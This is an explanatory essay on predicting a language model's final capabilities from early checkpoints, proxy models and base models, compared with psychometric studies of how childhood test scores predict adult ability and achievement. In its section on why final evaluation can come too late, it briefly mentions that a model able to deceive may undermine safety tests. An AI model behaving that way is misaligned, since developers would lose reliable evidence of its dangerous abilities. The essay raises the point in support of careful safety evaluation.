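# Predicting a model's eventual capabilities from early training checkpoints

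## What is being predicted, and from what?

Forecasting a language model's capabilities means estimating, while the model is still in training, what it will be able to do at the end. A large language model learns from a very large body of text and can then write, answer questions, produce code and operate other software. Training takes weeks or months, and the developer learns most of what the model can do only near the end. Until then, the developer has indirect evidence: scores from the partly trained model, scores from smaller models trained the same way, and results on tests easier than the ones that matter.

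Psychologists have studied a similar problem for about a century, asking how well a child's test scores predict what the adult achieves. They call the early measurement the predictor and the later outcome the criterion. If a university uses an entrance test to predict students' final grades, the test is the predictor and the grades are the criterion. For a language model, the predictor might be its score on mathematics questions a tenth of the way through training. The criterion might be the released model's score on the same questions, or something very different, such as how useful the model is to someone building a weapon.

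### How a developer makes a model

Most developers keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published everything about its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training timetable. The larger of the two models has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that came next would have been more probable. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, which took about 44 days on a cluster that grew from 512 to 1,024 chips. It then went through two short stages, "midtraining" on 100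 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and instructions, and a long-context stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

During training, the training program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete, working model that anyone with the file can test, copy, or resume training from.

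Post-training turns the base model into a product. The Olmo team trained its base model first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This took about nine of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. The team ran each stage several times with different settings because, as Ettinger and colleagues admit, the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining. After the release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1 Think, so forecasters need to specify which version they mean by "the final model".

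Evaluation and release come last. Developers of the most advanced models test for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, and several have published safety frameworks for making decisions based on the results. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

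### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, developers most closely watch the loss, which is the average error of the model's next-token predictions. The error of each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text. With natural logarithms, the errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor,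 since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.

The text has to be "held out", meaning kept apart from the training data, or the model could score well by memorising it. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI published results for the base versions of 13 of its models, all tested on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. The results would have been different with another set of data or another tokenizer, the rule for cutting text into tokens, because longer tokens leave the model more to guess at each step. Losses from two laboratories are therefore hard to compare, but losses from successive checkpoints of one run are easy to compare if they are measured on the same text.

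Loss is useful in practice because it moves smoothly when other scores are stuck at zero, but it does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that developers ultimately care about performance on tasks.

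### Three different forecasts

"Predicting capabilities from early results" can mean three things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

A same-run forecast uses an early checkpoint to predict a model's capabilities at the end of the same training run. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores on a test of how-to instructions for many checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.09 after 9,000 training steps, 2.61 after 46,000 and 7.10 after 187,000, a fifth of the way through pretraining. The first score alone gives almost nothing to extrapolate from. A straight line through the other two gives about 31 at the end of pretraining, but the model reached only 10.43.

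In a small-to-large forecast, the developer trains small, cheap models, often called proxy models, and infers from them how a separate large model will turn out. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. To forecast loss, developers use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. Task scores change less regularly with size. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller Olmo 3 base model scored 40.0 and the larger scored 43.8, while on HumanEval, a programming test, they scored 49.1 and 65.8. Very small models often do no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and a score at chance can't be used to predict how a bigger model will do.

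The pretrained-to-finished forecast goes from a base model to the product that people use. Olmo's score on MATH rose from 43.8 for the base model to 96.2 for Olmo 3.1 Think. The scores come from separate test suites, and the finished model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the difference is not a clean measure of added ability. It is still far larger than the difference between the two sizes of base model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses in OpenAI's data although almost three years separated them. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. A change of tokenizer between the two models may have distorted the comparison.

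A forecast also needs to define where pretraining ends. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 1.59 on the how-to test after its main pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining, and 5.96 after post-training. Ettinger and colleagues reasonably count midtraining as part of making the base model. A forecaster who stopped just before midtraining would have missed that it raised the score fourfold, and might have credited the gain to post-training.

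Developers often want to use a partly trained small model to predict what a fully trained large one will be able to do. This prediction spans all of these gaps at once, and the errors from each one accumulate.

### Ranking, score and threshold

Forecasts also differ in what they predict. A ranking forecast predicts which of several models will do better, a score forecast predicts a model's numerical score, and a threshold forecast predicts whether a model will reach a level fixed in advance.

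Suppose a developer trains five models, each on a different mixture of data, and tests them at an early checkpoint and again at the end of training. Its previous generation of models gained 15 points between the two tests, so it forecasts each final score by adding 15 to the early one. It has set a capability threshold at 50 points. These numbers are invented.

| Model | Early score | Forecast of final score | Actual final score | Forecast to reach 50? | Reached 50? |
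|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 29 | 36 | No | No |
| B | 18 | 33 | 48 | No | No |
| C | 20 | 35 | 52 | No | Yes |
| D | 22 | 37 | 54 | No | Yes |
| E | 26 | 41 | 60 | No | Yes |

The forecast ranked all five models in the correct order. Its scores were inaccurate, because the models gained 30 points on average rather than the predicted 15. It was also useless as a warning, because the developer expected no model to reach the threshold and three did.

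The usual statistics can hide this. The early scores have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Here the squared distances are 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36, which average 16. The final scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. A standard score is the number of standard deviations a result lies above or below the mean, so it can be compared across tests with different scales. Model E has a standard score of (26 − 20) / 4 = 1.5 on the early test and (60 − 50) / 8 = 1.25 on the final one.

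The correlation between two tests, written *r*, is the average of the products of these paired standard scores. It runs from −1, when the points fall exactly on a falling line, through 0, when there is no straight-line relation, to +1, when they fall exactly on a rising line. For the five models it is 0.975. Psychologists call the correlation between a predictor and its criterion the predictive validity, and they would consider this value very high. But adding the same number of points to every forecast, whether 15 or 100, doesn't change the correlation. An error that all the models share equally therefore cancels out when the developer compares them with one another, but not when the developer compares a forecast with a fixed threshold.

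Researchers judge different kinds of forecast by different measures. Patel and colleagues used small models to choose among 25 collections of training data, and measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs that the small models put in the right order. They also used the first 80,000 steps of an Olmo 3 run to forecast test scores at 1.4 million steps, and measured how far off those forecasts were. A conventional forecast from loss missed by an average of almost six points out of 100 across ten tests. An error of that size may be acceptable for planning, but it is larger than the four-point gap between models B and C in the table, which finished on opposite sides of the threshold.

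A ranking can replace a threshold forecast only when the developer already knows whether one of the models crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments of this kind. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model the developer judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new one is acceptable too. This helps with models behind the frontier, but it can't show that a model expected to be the strongest yet is safe.

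Threshold forecasts also raise the question of which mistake is worse. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how Stella Biderman and colleagues tried to forecast whether a large model would memorise a particular passage of its training text, using both small, fully trained models and early checkpoints of the large one. A false alarm would cost the developer a cheap trial run, while a miss would mean paying for a full training run and getting a model that leaks the passage. Biderman's team therefore argued that forecasters should focus on catching as many true cases of memorisation as possible.

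### Why the final evaluation can come too late

Developers can reasonably wait for the finished model before addressing some dangers. The Frontier Model Forum argues that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so developers can deal with it shortly before then. Other dangers arise earlier. Somebody may steal the model's parameters during training, and a capable thief could complete the training without the developer. Olmo's base model was complete after about 47 days, and the remaining post-training took nine. A model that can act on its own may do something unexpected during testing, even in a controlled setting, and one that can deceive may undermine the tests. Developers also often use a new model internally before releasing it to the public.

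Thorough testing at every checkpoint would remove the need to forecast, but it is slow. Automated tests take days, according to the Forum, and closer examination of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks, with expert review and repeated attempts to elicit its best performance. The most realistic tests, in which novices attempt parts of a simulated attack with and without the model's help, cost so much that developers may not be able to run them on every model. Automated tests can also mislead, because an early model may be unable to follow the instructions before fine-tuning. In that case, a low score is not evidence that the finished model will be safe.

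## How well do early measures of human ability predict later achievement?

An early checkpoint may fail a test because it can't yet follow the instructions. Psychologists have the same problem with babies, since a seven-month-old can't define a word or complete a pattern. In the Colorado Longitudinal Twin Study, which began enrolling infant twins in 1985, researchers observed how the babies behaved, then gave the same people age-appropriate ability tests until they were about 29. CU Boulder's *What does a baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence?* (2025) lists some of the seven infant measures, including vocalising, staying on task and preferring new toys to familiar ones.

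Two of the measures weakly predicted adult ability. *Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood* (Gustavson, Borriello and colleagues, 2025) found that adult general cognitive ability, a composite score similar to IQ, had a correlation of 0.16 with the baby's interest in new objects and 0.18 with the tester's rating of how well the baby stayed on task. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the later score that a straight-line forecast accounts for, so each measure accounts for about 3%. CU Boulder puts the figure for the infant tests together at about 13%.

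The forecasts improved quickly as the children grew. Hedrih (2025), in *Cognitive ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds*, reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 between scores from age seven onward and later scores.

### From age 11 to old age

The longest follow-ups come from Scotland. On 1 June 1932, schools there gave the Moray House Test, a 45-minute test of mostly verbal reasoning, to 87,498 children born in 1921, almost everyone of that age. In June 1947 they gave it again, to 70,805 children born in 1936. *Cohort Profile Update* (Taylor, Pattie and Deary, 2018) describes how researchers later recruited 550 people from the first survey, at about 79, and 1,091 from the second, at about 70. These groups, the Lothian Birth Cohorts, took the same test again with the same time limit.

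*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) cites Scottish surveys in which test scores at age 11 had a correlation of 0.67 with scores 59 years later and 0.54 with scores 79 years later. *Developmental changes in high cognitive ability children* gives a higher range for the same surveys, 0.73 to 0.78, probably because it corrects for how select the surviving volunteers were. On either set of figures, a single test at age 11 accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores among people in their 70s.

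Selective survival is a serious problem in studies this long. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, followed a sample of 1,208 children from the 1947 survey, chosen by birthday to represent the whole country. They found 635 members of the sample alive and living in Great Britain in 2013. Of these, the 131 who took a set of tests by telephone at 77 had scored higher than average as children and had gone further in education.

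The accuracy of predictions from the childhood score also depended on the later test. A childhood IQ test correlated 0.72 with a test of pronouncing irregular words, which people can do only if they already know the words. It correlated 0.50 with a composite of memory, speed and reasoning tests. Adding a second childhood test and information about schooling raised the correlation with the pronunciation test to 0.81. The best combination of childhood IQ and schooling reached only 0.57 for the composite.

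Breit and colleagues combined 1,288 correlations between earlier and later test scores from 205 longitudinal studies with 87,408 participants. For people first tested at 20 and retested five years later, they estimated a correlation of 0.76 across all abilities and 0.80 for general intelligence. Correcting for measurement error, which lowers correlations between tests, raised the estimate across all abilities to 0.86. The correlations were low in preschool children, rose steeply through childhood and levelled off at around 20. They stayed high in old age, although studies of healthy volunteers tend to leave out people with dementia.

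They also worked out how long a score remains useful. Some psychologists ask for a correlation of at least 0.80 before using a test to make decisions about an individual. General intelligence scores don't meet that standard in children younger than six. Scores from age eight meet it for almost two years, scores from age 12 for about four, and scores from age 18 onward for about six.

A correlation describes a group, so even a high one allows large changes in individuals' scores. Breit and colleagues warn that a person's score can change greatly in a short time, especially after illness or a drastic change of schooling. *Instability in longitudinal childhood IQ scores of Guatemalan high SES individuals* also cites research in which individuals' scores fluctuated considerably before adulthood. A school placing a child therefore has to allow for a wide range of outcomes.

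### The simplex pattern

When researchers test the same people many times, the correlation between two tests usually shrinks as the gap between them grows. Psychologists call this a simplex pattern. The simplest process that produces it is a chain in which each year's ability equals a fraction of the previous year's plus a change unrelated to anything earlier. If the correlation from one year to the next is *ρ*, the correlation across *k* years is *ρ*^*k*.

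If ability scores correlate at 0.95 from one year to the next, multiplying the yearly correlations gives 0.77 after five years, very close to the estimate for young adults. Over longer gaps, this method gives correlations that are far too low. It gives about 0.17 after 35 years, but *Genes Determine Stability and the Environment Determines Change in Cognitive Ability* reports a correlation of 0.74 among 1,237 men who took a military aptitude test in early adulthood and again 35 years later.

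| Gap between tests | Chain with a yearly correlation of 0.95 | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.77 | 0.76 (first tested at 20) |
| 35 years | 0.17 | 0.74 (first tested in early adulthood) |
| 59 years | 0.05 | 0.67 (first tested at 11) |
| 79 years | 0.02 | 0.54 (first tested at 11) |

The comparison is rough because the people and tests differ from row to row, but no reasonable adjustment would make the chain fit. Some part of the differences between people must persist. Suppose that 65% of the variation in scores is permanent, 25% comes from differences whose correlation is multiplied by 0.7 each year, and 10% is measurement error. The correlation between scores *k* years apart is then 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.7^*k*, which is 0.83 after one year, 0.69 after five and 0.65 after 20. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Breit and colleagues found. The correlation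 fell steeply as short gaps between tests lengthened, then levelled off at about 0.69 after roughly five years. In children younger than eight, it kept falling.

Researchers disagree about what the permanent part consists of. In *Continuity of Genetic and Environmental Influences on Cognition Across the Life Span*, Tucker-Drob and Briley (2014) pooled 15 samples of twins and adopted children and attributed nearly all of the rise in stability during childhood to genetic factors. They caution that genes may work partly through surroundings, since a child who likes books may seek out more of them. Arnold Sameroff and colleagues, whom they quote, suggested that a stable score may reflect stable circumstances, because children with poor family and social environments at birth usually still had them at 13.

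If a child's circumstances keep their score stable, changing those circumstances should change the score. The clearest test comes from Romania, where researchers randomly assigned abandoned infants to stay in institutions or move to good foster homes. At 54 months, the children who stayed had an average IQ of 73, those in foster care 81, and a comparison group from the community 109, according to Tucker-Drob and Briley's summary. Milder interventions have had smaller effects. The IQ gains from the Perry Preschool programme, an American experiment, had vanished by the third year of school, though its social and economic benefits lasted into adulthood. A forecast from an early score therefore depends on the child's later circumstances, which few studies have deliberately changed.

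### Why infant tests predict poorly

Michael Lewis and Harry McGurk concluded in 1972 that infant scales were "invalid as measures of future potential". The Colorado correlations of 0.16 and 0.18 indicate only slightly more predictive value. They are low mainly because the infant tests measure skills such as looking at toys and making sounds, while the adult tests measure reasoning and language. A baby who concentrates well may learn faster later on, but the infant test can't measure what that baby has yet to learn.

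Genetic evidence from Gustavson and colleagues fits this explanation. They calculated polygenic scores for each twin, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on adult ability and educational attainment. The scores predicted cognitive ability from the age of one or two onward, but not performance on the infant measures. Changing the test lowers correlations among older people too. Breit and colleagues found that stability for general intelligence was about 0.10 lower when researchers used a different test the second time.

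Infant scores are also noisier, as both Gustavson and colleagues and Hedrih note. Noise can't fully explain why early scores are weak predictors, because Breit and colleagues found almost the same rise in stability with age after correcting for measurement error. But they had reliability figures for only 45 samples, and their literature search excluded papers about infants, so their result applies better to preschool children than to seven-month-old babies.

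Toddlers' test scores predict later IQ better than infants' scores do. *Trajectories of child cognitive development during ages 0–3 in rural Western China* reports that, among 1,245 children, scoring one standard deviation higher at 6 to 12 months was associated with a preschool IQ 0.15 standard deviations higher. At 22 to 30 months, the same difference in scores was associated with a preschool IQ 0.39 standard deviations higher.

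*Neurodevelopmental outcomes in adolescents born very and extremely preterm* reports correlations of 0.71 (19 children) and 0.76 (20 children) between tests at 12 and 18 months and reasoning scores in adolescence, which seems to contradict the findings above. With so few children, the true value behind the 0.71 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Some children born very early also have lasting impairments, which are easier to detect in infancy than differences between healthy babies, so early tests may be better at identifying serious problems than future talent.

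### What top-scoring children went on to do

The studies discussed so far compare one test with another. Predicting achievement is harder, because a patent or a doctorate also depends on interest, effort and opportunity. The largest body of evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It has followed more than 5,000 people in five cohorts.

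Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* explains how the study chose most of its participants. Children of about 12 or 13 who scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test could take the SAT, an entrance exam for university applicants four or five years older. Many of the children had never studied algebra. The ordinary test couldn't separate good pupils from extraordinary ones, since both got nearly everything right, but on the SAT their scores spread out as widely as those of the older students. Hard tests fail to separate very small language models for the opposite reason, since their scores bunch together at chance.

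SMPY's best-known result concerns differences within the top 1%. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 such children into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores at 13, then compared their achievements more than 25 years later. In the general population, fewer than 2% of people earn a doctorate, about 1% hold a patent, and under 1% publish a refereed paper in science or technology. The bottom quarter's rates were well above these, and the top quarter's were much higher still. They conclude that there is no level beyond which more ability stops mattering.

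An earlier comparison of 1,975 participants showed the same pattern for mathematics scores alone. By about age 33, the top quarter had earned more doctorates in mathematics and science, held more patents and had more often won tenure at leading universities. About 30% of children who scored at least 500 on either part of the SAT later earned a doctorate, compared with 50% of those who scored at least 700. Only about one child in 10,000 scores at least 700 on the mathematics part at the age these children took it.

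*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) studied 380 of these exceptional scorers at an average age of 33.6. About 52% of the men and 54% of the women had a doctorate, including medical and law degrees. Only 14.5% of the group had a patent, though this was more than ten times the national rate. An exceptional score before age 13 therefore identified people who were unusually likely to get a patent, but most of them had not done so by the time of the study.

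The follow-up included a comparison group of 586 people whom SMPY had recruited at about age 24, as new graduate students in leading American science and engineering departments. Ten years later, 26.6% of them held a patent. They were older when selected and had already chosen a technical career, so it isn't surprising that more of them held patents. Part of the gap arose because some of the children had qualified only on verbal ability. Among those who had qualified on mathematics, the patent rate was 19%. The graduate students and the group selected as children won posts at the top 50 universities at similar rates, even though the children had qualified on a single exam.

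Even by the age of 48, only 160 of the 563 people in another SMPY group, all from the top 1%, had a patent or a refereed publication in any field. Among those 160, mathematics and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the differences in which kind of creative work they did. Adding a test of spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating shapes, raised that to 18%, so the first two scores had missed an ability relevant to the kind of work people went on to do.

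Duke University ran a separate talent search, and researchers used it to repeat the study of one-in-10,000 scorers. They did not repeat the comparison of quarters within the top 1%. Lubinski and Benbow report the results for 259 Duke participants and 320 from SMPY:

| Outcome | Duke | SMPY |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 39% | 24% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |
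| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one book | 2% | 3% |

Both groups far exceeded the normal rates, so the central finding held up, but the rates themselves transferred less well. Using SMPY's rates to forecast Duke's would have overestimated the patent rate by two-thirds and underestimated the publication rate by more than a third, even though both programmes used the same exam, similar cut-offs and children of the same age.

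The ability the test measured may not explain everything these children achieved. SMPY also offered them accelerated courses, and Lubinski and Benbow believe such opportunities can markedly improve the development of talent. Families who enter a talent search probably also differ from those who don't. The scores can still predict achievement if these factors contributed to it, but it is risky to apply the same forecast to children who receive no such help.

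A high cut-off also misses nearly everyone who later succeeds. In a population of one million, 100 people would score in the top one in 10,000. At SMPY's rate, 14 or 15 of them would later hold a patent, compared with about 10,000 people in the whole population at the national rate. The top scorers are much more likely than average to hold a patent, but they would make up only about one in 700 patent holders.

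### Terman's study and the laureates it turned away

The psychologist Lewis Terman began the first large study of this kind at Stanford around 1920, selecting 1,528 children whose IQs put them roughly in the top 1%. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues report that 27% of the men and 4% of the women later earned doctorates. These rates were high for their generation, but most of the group did not earn a doctorate.

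William Shockley and Luis Alvarez both took the test for Terman's study as boys and were rejected because they scored below the cut-off. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, while none of the children Terman accepted won a Nobel Prize.

The story is weak evidence that IQ tests can't identify genius, though it is often told as proof. Terman's study was too small to show whether the test predicted Nobel Prizes. Suppose an average child has a one-in-a-million chance of winning one, and a child in Terman's group had a hundred times that chance. The expected number of laureates among the 1,528 children is then 0.15, so the most likely result by far is none. The study does show that a strict cut-off will exclude some people who go on to the very highest achievement, which should worry anyone who relies on a cut-off as a safeguard.

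In Project Talent, an American study that began in 1960, 30% of men and 5% of women in the top 1% earned doctorates, almost the same as in Terman's group. In SMPY's first two cohorts, recruited in the 1970s, the figures were 28% and 24%. The men's rate hardly changed in half a century, while the women's rose about fivefold between Project Talent and SMPY because universities and professions had opened to them. No childhood test could have detected that change, so a forecast for women based on the older studies would have been badly wrong.

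### How children differ from checkpoints

Nearly all of this evidence is about rank. When psychologists report that ability is stable, they mean that people who scored above their peers at 11 tend to do so at 70. The scores themselves can still rise. *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test* (Deary, Harris and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cohort born in 1936 averaged 49.3 out of 76 on the Moray House test at age 11 and 64.6 at age 70. Predicting that each child would get the same score at 70 would have been about 15 points too low on average, even though the correlation between the two scores was roughly 0.67. IQ scores don't show this growth, because test designers set the average at 100 for every age.

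A forecast of whether a model will reach a capability threshold has to include growth, which IQ scores leave out because they compare children with others of the same age. Psychologists can add that growth back, since they have tested many children of every age and know how much a typical 11-year-old improves. A developer training the largest model yet has no earlier models of that size from which to estimate typical growth.

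The developer also usually lacks a population of models to study. Breit and colleagues could draw on tens of thousands of people with both an early and a late score. A company may train one very large model at a time, and a hundred checkpoints of that model are still only one case. Smaller models can supply some of the missing cases, but only if the large model develops in the same way. Nobody knows how often models acquire a dangerous ability that no model has had before, whereas Lubinski and Benbow knew how common patents were before they looked at their top scorers.

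In other respects, the developer is much better placed than the psychologist. Deary and Brett ended up with 131 of 1,208 people, whereas every saved checkpoint remains available for testing. People remember test questions, and Breit and colleagues cite practice effects lasting seven years or more. A saved model does not learn from a test unless someone trains it on the questions, so researchers can repeat the test without practice effects. They can also measure the model's loss at any step and examine its internal workings. They can repeat a small training run with one change, or copy a checkpoint and finish its training in two different ways. With children, that kind of experiment has been possible only in rare circumstances like those in Romania. Repeating the largest training runs is possible but expensive.

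The developer also decides what happens to the model after the early test. Terman couldn't know which professions would admit the girls he selected, but a developer can write down the planned data, midtraining and reinforcement learning before forecasting. If the plan changes, the developer can rerun the smaller experiments behind the forecast and make a new one. The developer loses this control if it publishes the parameters or someone steals them.

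## Why do the best early scorers usually slip back?

Children who score highest on an early test usually do less well, relative to their peers, on a later one. The same happens to models that lead an early comparison. An extreme score usually reflects both ability and some luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, even if nothing has gone wrong with the child or the model.

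### Galton's heights

The English scientist Francis Galton first noticed the effect in plants. Large seeds produced smaller offspring, and very small seeds produced larger ones. He wanted human evidence too, so he offered prizes for family records and obtained the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the male scale, then averaged each couple's heights to get what he called the mid-parent height. On average, the children's heights differed from the population average by two-thirds as much as the mid-parent height did. If a couple's mid-parent height was three inches above average, their children were typically two inches above average.

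Galton found that the children of unusually tall parents were typically closer to average height than their parents were, and that the parents of an exceptionally tall man were typically only one-third as far above average as he was. He explained both findings by the large number of people of roughly average height, which makes an exceptionally tall man more often the unusually tall son of ordinary parents than the typical son of unusually tall ones. Galton also thought that children inherit partly from remoter ancestors, whose heights average out to the ordinary. This can't explain the second finding, because parents don't inherit height from their sons.

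The two fractions differ only because the average height of two people varies less than the height of one person. When heights are converted to standard scores, both fractions become 0.47 (the square root of 2/3 × 1/3), which is the correlation between the heights of children and mid-parents. Galton stressed that, despite this regression, gifted couples are still much more likely than others to have gifted children.

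### The size of the slip

For standard scores, the best straight-line forecast is:

expected later score = correlation × early score

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.6, and a child scores three standard deviations above the mean on the first. The child's expected score on the second is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Actual scores vary around this expected score with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. To reach +3 again, the child has to beat the expected score by 1.2, or 1.5 times that 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of such children will do so, compared with 0.135% of all children, so this child is still about fifty times as likely as the average child to score +3 or higher.

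The overall spread of scores doesn't shrink between tests. As many children reach +3 on the second test as on the first, but about nine in ten of those who reach it on the second scored lower the first time.

The formula fits a British twin study in *Developmental changes in high cognitive ability children*. The researchers picked out 1,580 children who had scored above 115 at age seven. Their average fell from 118 at that age to 108 at 21, so their lead over the population mean of 100 shrank from 18 points to 8. A correlation of about 0.44 would produce that fall. With the same correlation, a second group that averaged 106 at seven would average between 102 and 103 at 21, and its actual average was 102. The observed correlation between scores at seven and 12 was 0.45, probably this low partly because the tests changed from age to age.

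The researchers suggest that the high scorers may have failed to consolidate some abilities at a critical period. Regression to the mean explains the fall without any such failure. It also explains why the 388 people who scored above 120 at age 21 had a wide range of earlier scores.

### Measurement error

A correlation can fall below 1 because people really changed or because the tests measured them badly. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. It can be estimated for the heights Galton collected. Half of the people he studied were within 1.7 inches of the average, and half of the recorded heights were wrong by more than two-thirds of an inch. Dividing the second distance by the first and squaring the result gives the share of the variation that came from error, about 15%, so the reliability was about 0.85.

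Psychologists usually treat an observed score as a true score plus an unrelated error. The errors widen the spread of the scores on both tests but do nothing to make them rise and fall together, so they lower the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the observed correlation between their scores can't be higher than √0.72, or about 0.85, even if nobody's ability changes. If the true correlation is 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.59, close to the figure in the worked example. Some of the slip in that example could therefore come from errors in the tests rather than a change in the child.

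Psychologists check a test's reliability by repeating it, checking whether its questions give consistent results, or comparing differently worded versions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) argues that researchers should apply the same checks to language models. It cites experiments in which trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case, but a developer who changes the prompt format between an early checkpoint and the final model could easily mistake the effect of the format for learning.

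### How much do training runs vary?

Chance also affects training. A number called the random seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it receives the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly similar across runs of the same size, but the models often gave different answers to individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs typically agreed at about 0.5. Two of the 50 runs went badly wrong, with sudden jumps in loss and falls in accuracy, and both were at the largest size.

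The researchers also tracked statistics of the parameters, such as their average size and spread, from checkpoint to checkpoint. In the two bad runs, these statistics departed from the usual pattern long before test scores fell. Their value as an early forecast was limited, however, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final scores reliably.

Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the ARC Challenge scores of a 1-billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions. They then trained 20 more models of that size, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. The tests whose scores fluctuated most between late checkpoints also varied most between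 runs. Developers can therefore learn which tests are noisy from one run, without training more models.

Published error bars often leave out the variation between training runs, which an error bar for a training decision has to include. A finished model's score depends partly on which questions the test includes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts this sampling error at ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. When the researchers repeated their fine-tuning, a short further stage of training, with only the seed changed, the results varied about twice as much. In contrast, *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) calls the choice of questions the dominant source of uncertainty and reports standard deviations below half a point across three seeds. The two findings are compatible because the VANTAGE-Bench team tested one finished model three times without retraining it.

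### The winner's curse

Developers often train many small models and pick the best. Suppose a developer tries 25 data recipes, each a different way of selecting and cleaning training text, and all 25 are equally good. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the winner will lead the average by about 3.9 points by luck alone. With 100 recipes, the lead will be about five points.

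If the recipes really do differ, also with a standard deviation of two points, measured scores will have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8, and the best of 25 will lead the average by about 5.6 points. Half of the variance comes from real differences, so the reliability is 0.5 and the winner's expected true lead is 2.8 points. The winning recipe will probably lose half its lead if the developer trains it again with a new seed. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

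### Can small models pick the best data?

The two-point figure is realistic. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations as high as two points between reruns of some recipes at 1 billion parameters. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 recipes, 14 sizes and three seeds, to measure how often results from small models correctly predict which of two recipes is better for a large one. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests and judged the large models by the average of three complete runs.

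Ranking the recipes by the scores of 150-million-parameter models, which need only about 2% of the computation, picked the better recipe in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. If the scores follow a bell curve, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, so about four-fifths of the lead a recipe has among the small models should remain, measured in standard deviations.

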